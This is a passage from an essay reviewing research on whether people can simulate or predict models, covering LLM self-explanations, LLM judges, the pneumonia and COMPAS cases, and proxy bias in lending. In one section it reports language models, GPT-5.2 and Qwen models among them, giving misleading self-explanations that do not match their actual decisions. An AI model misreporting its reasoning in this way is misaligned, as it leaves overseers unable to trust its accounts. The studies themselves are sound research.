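Before they saw explanations, students correctly predicted 63% of the outputs for film reviews and 71% for the census data. The team collected 2,166 responses but found a clear improvement in only two cases. LIME raised accuracy on the census data by 11 percentage points, and prototypes raised it by 9.5 points in the counterfactual test, each with a margin of error of about nine points. The other estimates ranged from a loss of 2.6 points to a gain of 7.4, and none was clearly different from zero.

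Students also rated how well each explanation showed why the model had made its prediction. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that students predicted the model's output more accurately when they rated the explanations higher. The combined explanations were among the highest rated but didn't clearly improve students' accuracy. This supports Lipton's warning about developers who tune explanations until users like them.

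We can infer little from these results about whether anyone can step through the models, because a model can be easy to predict even when stepping through it is impractical. The census network has two hidden layers of 50 nodes. Computing the second layer from the first takes 2,500 multiplications and 2,500 additions, or about seven hours at five seconds a step. Students who had never seen the network's parameters still predicted 71% of its outputs. In the study by Slack and colleagues, only 60% of participants got the right output from a tiny network by hand, though the people and tasks were too different to compare the two percentages directly.

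Conversely, a person might learn nothing from a poor explanation of a network with three hidden nodes and still be able to calculate its output in a few minutes.

### Predicting a language model's answers

Large language models are too big to step through, but they can write explanations of their own answers. Several studies from 2026 measure whether these explanations help someone predict the model's next answer.

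Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested whether 28 volunteers could predict the answers of GPT-4, a model from 2023, to yes-or-no questions. The questions take some factual reasoning, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. Volunteers saw a question, GPT-4's answer and a related follow-up question, and predicted GPT-4's answer to the follow-up. They then did the same with GPT-4's explanation also shown. The researchers used different methods to produce seven follow-ups for each of 50 starting questions.

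Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while average confidence on a five-point scale rose from 3.21 to 4.38. Accuracy rose most, by six points, when the follow-up added background facts to the question, but fell by two points when GPT-3.5 had written the follow-ups.

The volunteers' notes give some idea of why the explanations helped so little. An explanation was useful when it stated a criterion that also settled the follow-up, but often the explanation didn't mention the condition that had changed. Sometimes a persuasive but irrelevant detail led a volunteer to abandon a correct prediction. Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help people predict the model, but a gain of two points is weak support, because they acknowledge that the study was too small to measure small effects well. Confidence rose much more, which suggests that explanations can make people surer of their predictions without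 making those predictions much more accurate.

The team gave the same kind of task to two language models acting as judges. Explanations raised the weaker judge's accuracy by about 31 points on average and the stronger judge's by about 15. These gains are far greater than the volunteers', and they don't seem to reflect how people would answer. On questions the volunteers also answered, a language-model judge agreed with them about 60% of the time, both with and without explanations, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

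Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, used only language models to make the predictions. They tested the explanations of 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. In a typical test, a model reads a description of a patient, decides whether the patient has heart disease and explains its decision. One of five other language models then predicts the first model's decision about a second patient, who differs from the first in at most two features. It makes this prediction both with and without the explanation. The team used 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets.

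They report the improvement as a share of the improvement that was possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, for example, the explanation has removed 10 of the 30 percentage points of error, so the normalised gain is 33%. The 18 models had normalised gains of 11% to 37%, and accuracy improved by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points.

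An explanation could help because it describes how the model reached its decision, or just because it gives plausible reasons for the answer. To separate the two, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations did better in every family, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 points of normalised gain. The researchers take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. Even if they are right, about nine-tenths of the benefit came from reasons that another model could give without access to the first model's workings.

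The team classed between 5% and 15% of the explanations as highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the answer wrong after reading them. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and steering it into four women. It let the car continue, and its explanation was based on the principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women swapped places, it chose to swerve into the men, although anyone relying on that principle would have predicted that it would let the car continue into the women.

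A later study, *Would this change your answer?* (2026), did not find the same benefit. Five language models, from the small Gemma-3-12B to Opus 4.8, predicted how two Qwen models would behave when their input changed. The predictions were no more accurate with the Qwen models' explanations than with the transcript alone. After further training, the explanations helped the weaker predictors but made the stronger ones less accurate, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often false. The paper suggests that its different mix of tasks may explain why its results differ from those of Mayne and colleagues. If so, a gain measured on medical and business records may not carry over to other uses of the same kind of model.

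### Language models as judges

A language model is cheaper than a group of volunteers, but it may have enough information about the task to predict the outputs without the explanation. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* examined this by having language models of up to 15 billion parameters predict the outputs of text classifiers, such as one that infers a person's occupation from a short biography. On several datasets, a model correctly predicted more than 70% of the classifier's outputs from only a description of the task and the names of the categories, without any explanations or examples of the classifier's behaviour.

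The researchers had balanced the inputs so that the classifier was right on half of them. A judge that always gave the correct category would score only 50%. A judge that scored 70% must have reproduced at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes, perhaps because the same texts mislead both models. Adding explanations usually improved the score only slightly, and the pattern reversed for one of the four judges.

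The content of the explanations sometimes made no difference to the judges' average score. One method explained the category "dentist" with words such as "teeth" and "dentistry". Another used "scholarship" and "professor", which fit the category poorly. Judges averaged 71.2% with both methods on the biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons. The researchers think the judges mostly classified the texts themselves, but note that the results don't prove the judges ignored the explanations.

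Hiding the category names is one way to prevent this. A judge choosing between "Class 0" and "Class 1" can't use its knowledge of occupations until it works out what the labels mean. But an explanation can reveal their meaning. The researchers tested a trivial explanation that only attached the word "surgeon" to the label for surgeons, and it scored higher than every real method they compared it with. With that word, a judge can classify the biographies itself, even though the explanation doesn't describe how the classifier distinguishes surgeons from dentists.

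## Does stepping through a model reveal spurious correlations?

A good test score gives no warning of a spurious correlation. People hope that transparency will, because anyone who works through the calculation can see what the prediction depends on. Four things have to be true for this to protect anyone:

- The model relies on a pattern that will fail in use.
- The calculation shows that reliance.
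- The person doing the calculation recognises the pattern as misleading.
- That person then corrects the model or overrules its prediction.

Suppose stepping through a model reveals 80% of the misleading patterns it relies on. If people recognise 80% of those and act on 80% of the ones they recognise, they prevent the harm in only about half of all cases (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51).

### The pneumonia model

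*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a case that is often used as an illustration, including by Lipton and by Delcaillau and colleagues. In the mid-1990s, researchers trained several kinds of model to predict whether a patient with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset, a network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen patient who died as riskier than a randomly chosen patient who survived.

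One of the less accurate systems learned rules that people could read, including one that a history of asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, recalls that the modellers asked the doctors about this rule at the next project meeting, and the doctors thought the pattern was probably real. People with asthma pay attention to their breathing and get care sooner, and hospitals usually sent those with pneumonia straight to intensive care. This worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

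If a hospital had used such a model to decide whom to admit, it might have sent asthma patients home without the care that had kept their risk low. The test score couldn't reveal this danger because the held-out patients had received the same care as those in the training data.

Logistic regression had learned the pattern too, as a negative weight on asthma, which the team could change to zero or a positive number. They also knew ways to repair the network, such as retraining it without asthma patients. They rejected the network anyway because they couldn't tell what else it had learned. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also receive extra care, and the network might then rate them as safe to send home.

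The rule-based system had learned the asthma pattern, so Caruana and colleagues inferred that the network had learned it too. Anyone can check this kind of inference without transparency by giving a network the same patient twice, once with asthma and once without, and comparing the two risks. But someone has to think of testing asthma first, and the team thought of it because they could read the rule.

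Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the pneumonia datasets, with 14,199 patients, and trained a generalised additive model. This type of model has a graph for each input, showing how many points each value adds to or subtracts from the patient's risk. This one has 46 inputs and 10 extra terms for pairs of inputs, such as age and cancer. To make a prediction, a person looks up 56 numbers, adds them to a baseline and converts the total to a probability. At five seconds a step, the look-ups and additions take about nine minutes. The model was slightly more accurate than the alternatives, with an AUC of 0.857 compared with 0.843 for logistic regression.

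The graph for asthma again showed a lower risk, as did those for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The 1990s team had not noticed the last two patterns. (Caruana later named heart disease and chest pain.) The old rule-based system had learned no rules about chest pain or heart disease, so nobody could have found those patterns by reading it. A readable model therefore doesn't show everything a less readable one has learned from the same data.

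The odd shape of the heart rate graph also led the researchers to discover that 91% of patients had a recorded heart rate of zero. A zero meant that staff had not measured the heart rate or had assumed it was normal.

In all these cases, people found the pattern by reading part of the model, and running it would have been less reliable. Each graph averages zero across the training patients, so someone who steps through a prediction for a patient without asthma sees a small positive number for that input and has no reason to be alarmed. Delcaillau and colleagues use the asthma case to argue for modularity, meaning that people can interpret a large part of the model independently, which they list separately from simulatability. In Lipton's scheme, the case is better evidence for decomposability than for simulatability, because people could question the pattern only if they knew which input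 was asthma.

Whether the pattern is misleading also depends on what people use the model for. Caruana gives the example of an insurer that wants to predict deaths to set prices and reserves. Its asthma patients will presumably keep receiving the extra care, so its forecasts are more accurate if the model predicts a lower risk for them. The calculation is the same for the hospital and the insurer, so a person has to know the model's purpose to judge it.

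Repairing the model also takes judgement. Setting the asthma term to zero treats asthma patients as average, although doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor. A positive term fits that view better, but experts would have to choose its size. They can't estimate it from the data, because most of the asthma patients had received aggressive treatment. Caruana says that deleting asthma from the data would not solve the problem, and recommends keeping the input and editing the trained model. One likely reason is that the inputs also include wheezing, which could take over part of asthma's role if developers retrained the model without asthma.

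### When a weight changes sign

In Lipton's flu example, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative. To illustrate, suppose a clinic has the following records for 2,000 people.

| Group | People | Flu cases | Share with flu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older, vaccinated | 800 | 200 | 25% |
| Older, unvaccinated | 200 | 60 | 30% |
| Younger, vaccinated | 200 | 10 | 5% |
| Younger, unvaccinated | 800 | 80 | 10% |

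In both age groups, the share with flu is five percentage points lower among vaccinated people. But most of the vaccinated people are older, and older people catch flu more often, so the overall share with flu is higher among vaccinated people (210 of 1,000, or 21%) than among unvaccinated people (140 of 1,000, or 14%).

A linear model whose only input is vaccination (1 for yes, 0 for no) learns

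risk = 14% + 7% × vaccinated.

If the developers add an input for being older, the model learns

risk = 10% + 20% × older − 5% × vaccinated.

Adding age changes the weight on vaccination from +7 to −5, though the records are the same. Anyone can step through either model in seconds. For a vaccinated person, the model without age gives 14% + 7% = 21%, which is the share of vaccinated people in the records who had flu. Each step is correct, but stepping through the model doesn't reveal that the seven points come from age.

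The model without age fails if the clinic changes its policy. If the clinic vaccinates everyone, this model predicts that 21% will have flu, up from 17.5% in the records. If vaccination has the same effect as before, the true share will fall to 15%, as the model with age predicts, because 250 older and 50 younger people will have flu.

So the calculation shows that the prediction depends on vaccination, but it doesn't show that vaccination is standing in for age. A reader who knows that vaccines protect people would be suspicious of the +7, just as the modellers were suspicious of the asthma rule. If the input were an unfamiliar blood test, most readers wouldn't know what sign to expect. Even a plausible sign doesn't prove much, because adding another input, such as weak immunity, could change the weight again.

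Caruana and colleagues give the same warning about their own model. If they added or removed inputs and retrained it, some of the other graphs would change. Their graph for age has small jumps in risk at 67 and 86. They suggest that retirement might explain the first jump and that doctors might treat patients over 85 differently. But even though they built the model and can see every term, they don't know which details to believe, because they can't rule out chance patterns in the training data or the influence of other inputs.

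### Apartment prices and a visible mistake

People may not notice or act on a model's fault even when it is in plain view. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018). In four randomised experiments, 3,800 laypeople from Mechanical Turk estimated apartment prices on the Upper West Side of New York with the help of a linear model.

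Some participants saw the model's weights and others saw only its predictions. The model also had either two inputs, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, or eight, including the number of bedrooms and the distance from the subway. A further group had no model. All participants saw all eight facts about each apartment. For almost every apartment, the groups with a model also saw the same prediction, so differences between those groups came from how the researchers presented the model.

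In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then worked through twelve more. Those given a model guessed what it would predict, saw its actual prediction and then estimated the price themselves. The last two were unusual one-bedroom apartments. Apartment 11 was real and had two bathrooms, while apartment 12 was invented and had three. The model adds $350,000 per bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it priced both too high. Anyone who worked through the visible model for apartment 12 would see that the bathrooms alone added $1.05 million.

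People were best at guessing the predictions of the visible two-input model. They did worst with the visible eight-input model, even worse than people who couldn't see any weights. That model takes eight multiplications and eight additions, or 80 seconds at five seconds a step, so it easily meets Lipton's criterion for most purposes. The errors suggest that many participants didn't do the calculation. People who can step through a model may not do so when they have another task to finish.

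On the ten ordinary apartments, participants followed the visible two-input model no more closely than the hidden eight-input model. Their estimates were more accurate than those of people without a model, but copying the model's predictions would have made them more accurate still.

The table compares people who could see the model's weights with people who couldn't, on the unusual apartments.

| Experiment | People | Main change | Apartment 11 | Apartment 12 |
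|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | None | No clear difference in distance from the prediction; worse price estimates with visible weights | Smaller corrections with visible weights |
| 2 | 750 | Prices divided by ten | Same as experiment 1 | Same as experiment 1 |
| 3 | 1,000 | Own estimates before meeting the model | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| 4 | 800 | Warning for half the participants | Not used | Smaller corrections with visible weights, but only without the warning |

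The results for apartment 11 are mixed. In the first two experiments, the groups did not differ clearly in how far their estimates were from the model's prediction, but people who saw the weights gave estimates further from the real price. Distances from the prediction are hard to compare for this apartment because the two-input and eight-input models predicted different prices. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the apartment's layout may not have been strange enough. People without a model estimated its price more accurately than people with one.

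The pattern was clearer for apartment 12, where people who saw the weights stayed closer to the inflated prediction in both the original experiment and the repeat, which used prices more typical of the rest of the country.

The researchers had two explanations. People busy with a table of weights may overlook the odd layout. Participants may also have anchored on their own guess of the model's prediction, which stayed on the screen while they estimated the price. Those who could see the weights guessed high because they understood how the model worked. The others guessed too low, apparently because they assumed the model would account for the odd layout, and those low guesses may have pulled their price estimates down.

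In the third experiment, participants estimated all twelve prices before they heard about the model, and then revised their estimates. Showing the model's weights no longer did any harm. The experiment also measured how far people moved towards the model's prediction. Someone who first says $1 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.2 million has moved half the distance. People moved about as far for the visible two-input model as for the hidden eight-input one. They also moved about as far when the hidden model's predictions were labelled "human expert".

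In a pilot study, when people already knew the visible two-input model, their first estimates were closer to the model's predictions, which they hadn't yet seen, probably because they had learned the weights. A first estimate is therefore an independent opinion only if people give it before they learn how the model works.

The fourth experiment used only the two-input model and did not ask participants to guess its predictions. Half of them saw a message in red about the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without this warning, as before, participants who saw the weights corrected the model less than those who didn't, both on apartment 12 and on an even stranger apartment with three bathrooms in 350 square feet. With the warning, participants made larger corrections, and the difference between those who saw the weights and those who didn't was no longer significant.

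The fourth experiment is stronger evidence than the third because the researchers assigned the warning at random. The third differed from the first two in several ways, including a shorter practice phase, so the early estimates may not explain all of the change. The fourth also suggests that anchoring on an early guess isn't the whole explanation, since nobody in it made one. But the warning only removed the disadvantage of seeing the weights, and people who saw them did no better than people who didn't. In practice, someone or another model would also have to identify the unusual cases before people could be warned about them.

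Also, the model's fault was a missing interaction, not a spurious correlation. Bathrooms really do predict price, but the model had no way to make an extra bathroom worth less when there are few bedrooms. People may find it harder to notice something missing from a model than a weight with a surprising sign, like the one on asthma. The study covers only one kind of model and one kind of decision, and experts might have done better.

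Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, who are experts, found a fault in the model by looking at its weights. They saw that it would overvalue extra bathrooms and designed the unusual apartments accordingly, which they note would have been harder with a hidden model. They were looking for a fault, whereas the participants were trying to estimate prices. So visible weights may help someone audit a model before its release but do little for the people who later use its predictions.

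### Data scientists and planted faults

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues tested people whose job is to find such faults. They observed 11 data scientists at a large technology company examining a model that used 1994 census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Six worked with a generalised additive model and its graphs. The other five worked with a less readable model, an ensemble of decision trees, and post-hoc explanations from SHAP, which divides the credit for each prediction among the inputs.

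The researchers had altered the data to imitate problems that data scientists face. For 10% of the people with high incomes, they replaced the recorded age with 38, the average, as if someone had filled in missing values. The models therefore learned that being 38 predicts a high income. This correlation is truly spurious because it holds only where someone has filled in the age, not for people who really are 38.

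The effect appeared as a spike in the graph for age, and the researchers asked participants directly about the relationship between age and income. Only 4 of the 11 noticed a problem, even though the researchers counted any expression of confusion, suspicion or a need for more testing as noticing. One participant with the readable model saw the spike and accepted it: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." The participant had correctly read the model's reliance on the pattern from the graph, but did not recognise the pattern as misleading.

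Few people noticed the other planted faults either. Three noticed that two inputs contained the same information about education, three questioned the arbitrary ranges into which the researchers had sorted working hours, and one noticed that "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt" were the same category. Ten of the 11 doubted that a model trained on data from 1994 would work well today, but the researchers had asked them about this directly. This is consistent with the effect of the warning about apartments, where people also did better when someone pointed them towards the problem.

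Even so, the participants rated their understanding of the graphs at 5.6 out of 7 on average, and several trusted the tools because they were popular and publicly available.

The study had only 11 participants, too few to show whether the readable model helped more than SHAP. Kaur and colleagues followed it with a survey of 197 data scientists, who saw the same kinds of charts but couldn't explore the data. People with the readable model read the charts more accurately and found them less tiring to use. For about half of the respondents, the researchers rearranged the input names so that the least important inputs appeared most important.

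Respondents who saw these deliberately nonsensical charts were less confident that the model was reasonable, and users of the readable model became more sceptical than users of SHAP. But few in either group said they suspected a problem, and the charts made no significant difference to how ready people thought the model was for deployment. Across the survey, about two-thirds rated its readiness above the midpoint, and some of them relied on their general experience or on the model's accuracy.

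None of these data scientists had to calculate a prediction by hand. The study tests whether people recognise misleading patterns in a model they can read. Stepping through the same graphs would have given the data scientists the same information more slowly.

### Deep networks with a small last layer

Image classifiers are usually too large to step through, but Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021) made the last part of the calculation much smaller in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*. Most of a deep network turns a photograph into a list of numbers, called deep features, and a linear model at the end combines these into a score for each kind of object. In a standard network for ImageNet, a collection of photographs of 1,000 kinds of object, each score uses all 2,048 deep features. The researchers retrained the linear model with a penalty that sets most weights to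 zero. Each score then needed only 20 to 30 features, and in one network accuracy fell from 74.0% to 72.2%.

With 25 features, a person could calculate the score for one kind of object in about four minutes. They would have to take the feature values as given, though, because the rest of the network is as large as before. The features also have no names, so the researchers used pictures to show what a feature responds to, such as computer-generated images that activate it as strongly as possible. These pictures are post-hoc explanations, so although the calculation is small and transparent, the account of its inputs may be incomplete.

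In one test, workers on Mechanical Turk saw pictures of five features and their weights, but not the name of the object. They then chose which of three photographs the model would rate as most likely to show that object. They were right 63% of the time with the small last layer and 36% with the standard one, compared with 33% for guessing. The workers predicted the model's ratings from explanations without calculating any scores, but the results suggest that the few remaining features were easier to understand.

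Another test addressed spurious correlations directly. Workers saw six photographs that strongly activated one feature, three from each of two kinds of object. They said whether the photographs shared a pattern and, if so, whether it belonged to the objects or to their surroundings. Wong and colleagues counted patterns in the surroundings as spurious. Workers identified a shared pattern in 20% more cases with the small last layer, but they attributed a smaller share of those patterns to the surroundings, so the gain for spurious patterns alone was less than 20%.

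The researchers then checked some of the patterns by editing photographs. When they added a chain-link fence, the model with the small last layer labelled the photograph "ballplayer", and when they added water, it chose "snorkel". The workers, who had no training in machine learning, had picked out real weaknesses. But the researchers had already isolated each feature, collected suitable photographs and asked the workers whether the pattern was part of the object. That question would not have exposed the asthma rule, because asthma is a fact about the patient, not the surroundings.

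Wong and colleagues also examined two language models that classify online comments as toxic or harmless. One, Toxic-BERT, was already known to treat mentions of religions, nationalities and sexual identities as signs of toxicity. For each feature, the researchers listed the words that activated it most. With the small last layer, 27% of the words listed for toxicity referred to such groups. In the standard model, the share was only 7.5% even among the ten features with the largest weights, so someone who read only those ten could easily have missed the problem.

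Developers had trained the other model, Debiased-BERT, to remove this fault. Identity words no longer appeared as evidence of toxicity, but they made up 43% of the words listed for harmless comments. The correction had apparently replaced one spurious correlation with its opposite. The researchers tested this by adding "christianity" to the end of toxic sentences. With the small last layer, the model then classified 74% of them as harmless. The standard Debiased-BERT did so for 62%, although its last layer had shown much less evidence of the problem.

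## Does stepping through a model reveal unfairness?

People who call a risk score or loan decision unfair can mean different things. Someone may have calculated the score wrongly. The model may use an input that it shouldn't, such as race. Or it may give one group worse results than another, even though every calculation is correct and every input looks harmless.

Stepping through a model works best for finding a wrong calculation. It can also expose a forbidden input, but only if the model uses that input explicitly. It doesn't expose a proxy, which is an input that carries information about a protected attribute under another name. It does little to reveal unequal results, because they depend on the people the model is applied to as well as on the model.

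### Checking one person's score

COMPAS is a commercial system that courts and parole boards across the United States use to score how likely a defendant or prisoner is to commit another crime. Its maker, Northpointe, collects 137 variables through a questionnaire and keeps the formula secret. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) argue in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* that this secrecy is a more urgent problem than whether COMPAS meets any particular statistical definition of fairness.

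Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner, was denied parole after someone entered wrong data for his COMPAS score. He found the mistake on his form only after the decision. He couldn't get the decision changed because he had no way to show that the mistake had affected his score. With the formula, he could have calculated his score with the wrong answer and again with the right one.

He might not have needed long. According to the documentation, the score for violent crime is the sum of five weighted terms: age, age at first arrest, and three subscales for history of violence, history of noncompliance, and work and education. The subscales draw on 26 questionnaire items. Northpointe hasn't published how the items combine, but if each subscale just adds up its items, the calculation takes 32 steps, or less than three minutes at five seconds a step. A further step converts the result to a score from 1 to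 10 by comparing it with the local population. The calculation may therefore be short enough for Lipton's criterion, and fail it only because outsiders don't have the parameters.

A long questionnaire also leaves more room for mistakes. With a 1% error rate and independent errors, about 75% of forms with 137 entries would contain at least one wrong entry, and about 40% would contain two or more. Rudin and colleagues therefore overstate the problem when they warn that this error rate could put several wrong entries on almost every form. But a model with three inputs would have a wrong entry in only about 3% of cases, and the person checking it would have far less to read.

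People can still make mistakes when using small, open models. In California, someone using a very simple scoring system entered a value for a defendant's criminal history that was much too low. The defendant was released before trial and killed a bystander. Anyone with the file could have found the error in a minute, but nobody did in time. Defendants have good reason to look for mistakes that count against them but none to report mistakes in their favour, so somebody else has to check for those.

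### What secrecy hid about COMPAS

According to Northpointe's documentation, age is a linear term, so each extra year lowers the score by the same amount. Rudin and colleagues tested this on records from Broward County, Florida, most of which the news organisation ProPublica had published. They looked at the lowest score at each age, which should belong to someone arrested for the first time, with nothing else on the form to raise the score. If the documentation were right, these scores would lie on a straight line.

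The researchers estimate that each extra year of age lowers the violence score by 0.205 points up to about age 22, but by only 0.025 points after about 48. An extra year would therefore lower a 20-year-old's score by about eight times as much as a 60-year-old's.

This reconstruction assumes that the score is a sum of terms, that only the two age variables can lower it, and that the data include people with the lowest possible answers at most ages. The researchers had no data on the work and education items, so they could only partly check the last assumption. Northpointe could confirm or refute the curve immediately, and so could anyone else if the company published the formula.

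The shape of the curve matters for assessing ProPublica's 2016 report that COMPAS was biased against black defendants. Part of the evidence was a regression that estimated how race affected the score after accounting for age, criminal history and sex. It treated the effect of age as linear. Black defendants in the data had a median age of 27, compared with 33 for white defendants. If COMPAS gives young people higher scores than a straight line allows, such a regression can wrongly attribute the excess to race.

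Rudin and colleagues subtracted their age curve from the general score and used machine learning to predict what was left, with and without race as an input. The best method's typical error was 0.506 points with race and 0.520 without. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history.

This doesn't show that COMPAS is fair, and the researchers present it as a hypothesis. Much of the remainder may come from questionnaire items they didn't have, since criminal history also predicted it poorly. One item asks how hard it is for the person to find a job above minimum wage compared with others, which could be a proxy for poverty. The researchers point out that secrecy can hide a bias or make a fair model look biased.

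They also found people whose scores seemed far too low. One person with 40 earlier charges, including robbery with a deadly weapon, had the lowest possible violence score. Missing or mistyped data could explain this, but outsiders can't check.

Most of this is an argument for publishing models, whatever their size. If Northpointe let researchers run COMPAS on invented defendants who differ only in age, the researchers could plot how its scores change with age without seeing any of its parameters. Being able to step through the calculation matters more to someone like Rodríguez, who has one score to contest and no research team.

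### When a model uses race or sex openly

Anyone who steps through a linear model that includes race will see the weight on race, but they may not judge the model unfair. In *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) asked 160 Mechanical Turk workers to judge the fairness of such a model. They trained a logistic regression on the Broward County data to predict reoffending from race, age, the severity of the charge, and adult and juvenile records. Being African-American raised the predicted risk, with a weight of 0.177. They trained a second version on data they had altered to reduce the bias, and the weight dropped to −0.036.

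Each participant saw one version's predictions for six defendants and rated how fairly the software made each prediction, on a scale from 1 to 7. For two of the six, changing the defendant's race would have flipped the original model's prediction.

Each participant saw one of four kinds of explanation. Some saw the weights, shown as rows of plus and minus signs. Some saw how many people with each attribute had reoffended, and others saw how many past defendants with identical attributes had reoffended. The rest saw which changes would flip the prediction, such as that the model would have rated the defendant unlikely to reoffend if she had been white.

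On average, participants rated the original model as less fair than the altered one. They also gave lower ratings when a different race would have changed the prediction. This second gap was wider for participants shown which changes would flip the prediction than for those shown the weights.

Of the four kinds of explanation, the weights are closest to what a person sees when stepping through a model, although they were shown as plus signs, which can't be used to calculate a prediction. Someone with the actual numbers could take out the race term and check whether the prediction changed, which takes only a step or two, but they would have to think of doing it. Most defendants who checked their own prediction this way would have seen race in the calculation but found that removing it changed nothing, because race changed the prediction for only 23 of about 1,000 test defendants, all of them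 borderline cases.

Participants' earlier opinions also affected their ratings. A third of them thought it was fair to use race to predict crime, or were neutral about it. This group had the same explanations as everyone else but did not rate the original model as less fair than the altered one. Stepping through a model can show people that it uses race, but they still have to judge whether that is acceptable.

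Seeing a model's workings helps people understand what it does with its inputs. In *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019) asked 199 people 12 questions about a linear model that sorted applicants for a master's degree into four categories, from strong reject to strong accept. Some participants saw a bar chart of how the 15 weighted attributes added up, and others saw only the attributes and the decision. Some people in each group could also change an applicant's attributes and see the result. A control group saw only a list of the attributes.

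The control group answered about 4.6 questions correctly. Seeing the model's workings raised that by about one, and being able to change the attributes raised it by about two. People who could do both averaged 7.5 correct answers, so they still got more than a third of the questions wrong. People learned more from experimenting with a model than from seeing its workings, and experimenting doesn't require access to the parameters.

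Cheng and colleagues asked about trust, which was the same in every group, but not about whether the model was fair. They hid the names of three attributes so that participants couldn't rely on their existing beliefs about admissions. One participant complained that these "mystery variables" carried a lot of weight. The complaint is reasonable, since nobody can say whether an input is fair to use without knowing what it is.

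Trust did change in a study with a more obviously unfair model. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (Kaufman, Endres and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 818 people about a model that used sex as one of its five inputs and recommended loans to 24% of men and 1.4% of women. Participants judged seven scenarios, including one in which a man and a woman received different recommendations although their other inputs were identical. The model was a large ensemble of decision trees, so participants saw charts from post-hoc methods such as LIME and SHAP instead of stepping through it.

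People who understood the model better saw more bias in it and trusted it less. To test whether understanding was the cause, the researchers compared two versions of one chart, with and without explicit numbers for each input's effect. Adding the numbers raised comprehension by 0.68 standard deviations and perceived bias by 0.22, and lowered trust by 0.26. When the researchers used a fairer model, perceived bias fell by 0.33 standard deviations and trust rose by 0.44, so people's judgements followed the model's real behaviour to some extent.

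Showing participants a more complicated chart of the same unfair model reduced perceived bias by 0.27 standard deviations. Self-interest and agreement with the outcome seem to have mattered more. Trust was 1.26 standard deviations higher, and perceived bias was 0.98 lower, when participants thought the model would give them a loan or would be right to refuse them one.

The word "sex" in the list of inputs was also a strong hint. Some participants called even the fairer model discriminatory because it listed sex and age. This suggests that people readily object to a listed protected attribute, which is easier than noticing unequal treatment when none is listed.

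### A lender that asks about addresses

Goyal (2023) found in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* that explanations helped people detect bias when the model used a protected attribute, but not when the bias came through a proxy. With either kind of bias, people who saw explanations tended to agree more with the model's biased predictions. Telling people about the bias and about the proxy's link to the protected attribute helped them recognise indirect bias and make fairer decisions. Similarly, people estimating apartment prices with a model whose workings they could see needed a warning before they corrected its errors.

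Proxies are hard to detect from the calculation, as a small example shows. Suppose a lender approves anyone who has lived at one address for at least three years and refuses everyone else. Groups A and B each have 100 applicants, 80 of whom would repay a loan, but people in group B move house more often.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Approved | 80 | 40 |
| Approved and would repay | 72 | 38 |
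| Refused but would repay | 8 | 42 |

Stepping through this model takes one comparison. An applicant who has spent two years at her address can confirm in seconds that the lender applied its rule correctly, but the rule doesn't mention her group. Someone could repeat the comparison for all 200 applicants in about 17 minutes, but to learn anything about the two groups they would also have to record which group each person belonged to and count the approvals. They could do the same count for a neural network with a billion parameters without stepping through its computation.

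The rule also looks sensible from the lender's side. Of the 120 people it approves, 110 (92%) would repay, compared with 50 (63%) of the 80 it refuses. But it refuses 53% of the people in group B who would repay, compared with 10% in group A.

The reason is that a recent move means something different in each group. Among applicants who fail the rule, 40% of group A would repay, compared with 70% of group B. Some difference of this kind has to exist if the rule predicts anything. Suppose instead that a share *p* of those who pass would repay, and a share *q* of those who fail, in both groups alike. Since the groups repay equally often overall,

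80*p* + 20*q* = 40*p* + 60*q*,

which means that *p* = *q*, and the rule wouldn't help the lender at all. So the rule is either useless or less informative about one group than the other, and the words "at least three years" don't reveal which.

The gap in approvals also depends on where the lender does business. If the lender used the same rule in a town where both groups move equally often, the gap would disappear, even though a person stepping through the model would do the same calculation in both towns.

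Being able to read the rule helps somewhat. Anyone who knows that group B mostly rents may become suspicious at once, and an investigator who has found the gap knows where to look for its cause. Neither would be easy with 10,000 inputs that each carried a little information about the group. But the reader must already know about housing in the town, just as the doctors had to know how hospitals treat asthma.

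Even a count of approvals may not show how people fare. Narayanan (2025) argues in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that an algorithm's statistical properties are at best loosely related to what happens to people, so critics should examine the algorithm within the organisation that uses it. For example, if the lender's staff often make exceptions for customers they know, the real gap could be wider or narrower than the one in the table.

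### A risk score that uses only age

Rudin and colleagues give a real example of a fully transparent model that produces unequal results. Their model predicts that defendants aged 24 or younger will be arrested again within two years, and makes no such prediction for anyone older. They call it the most transparent non-trivial model they could find.

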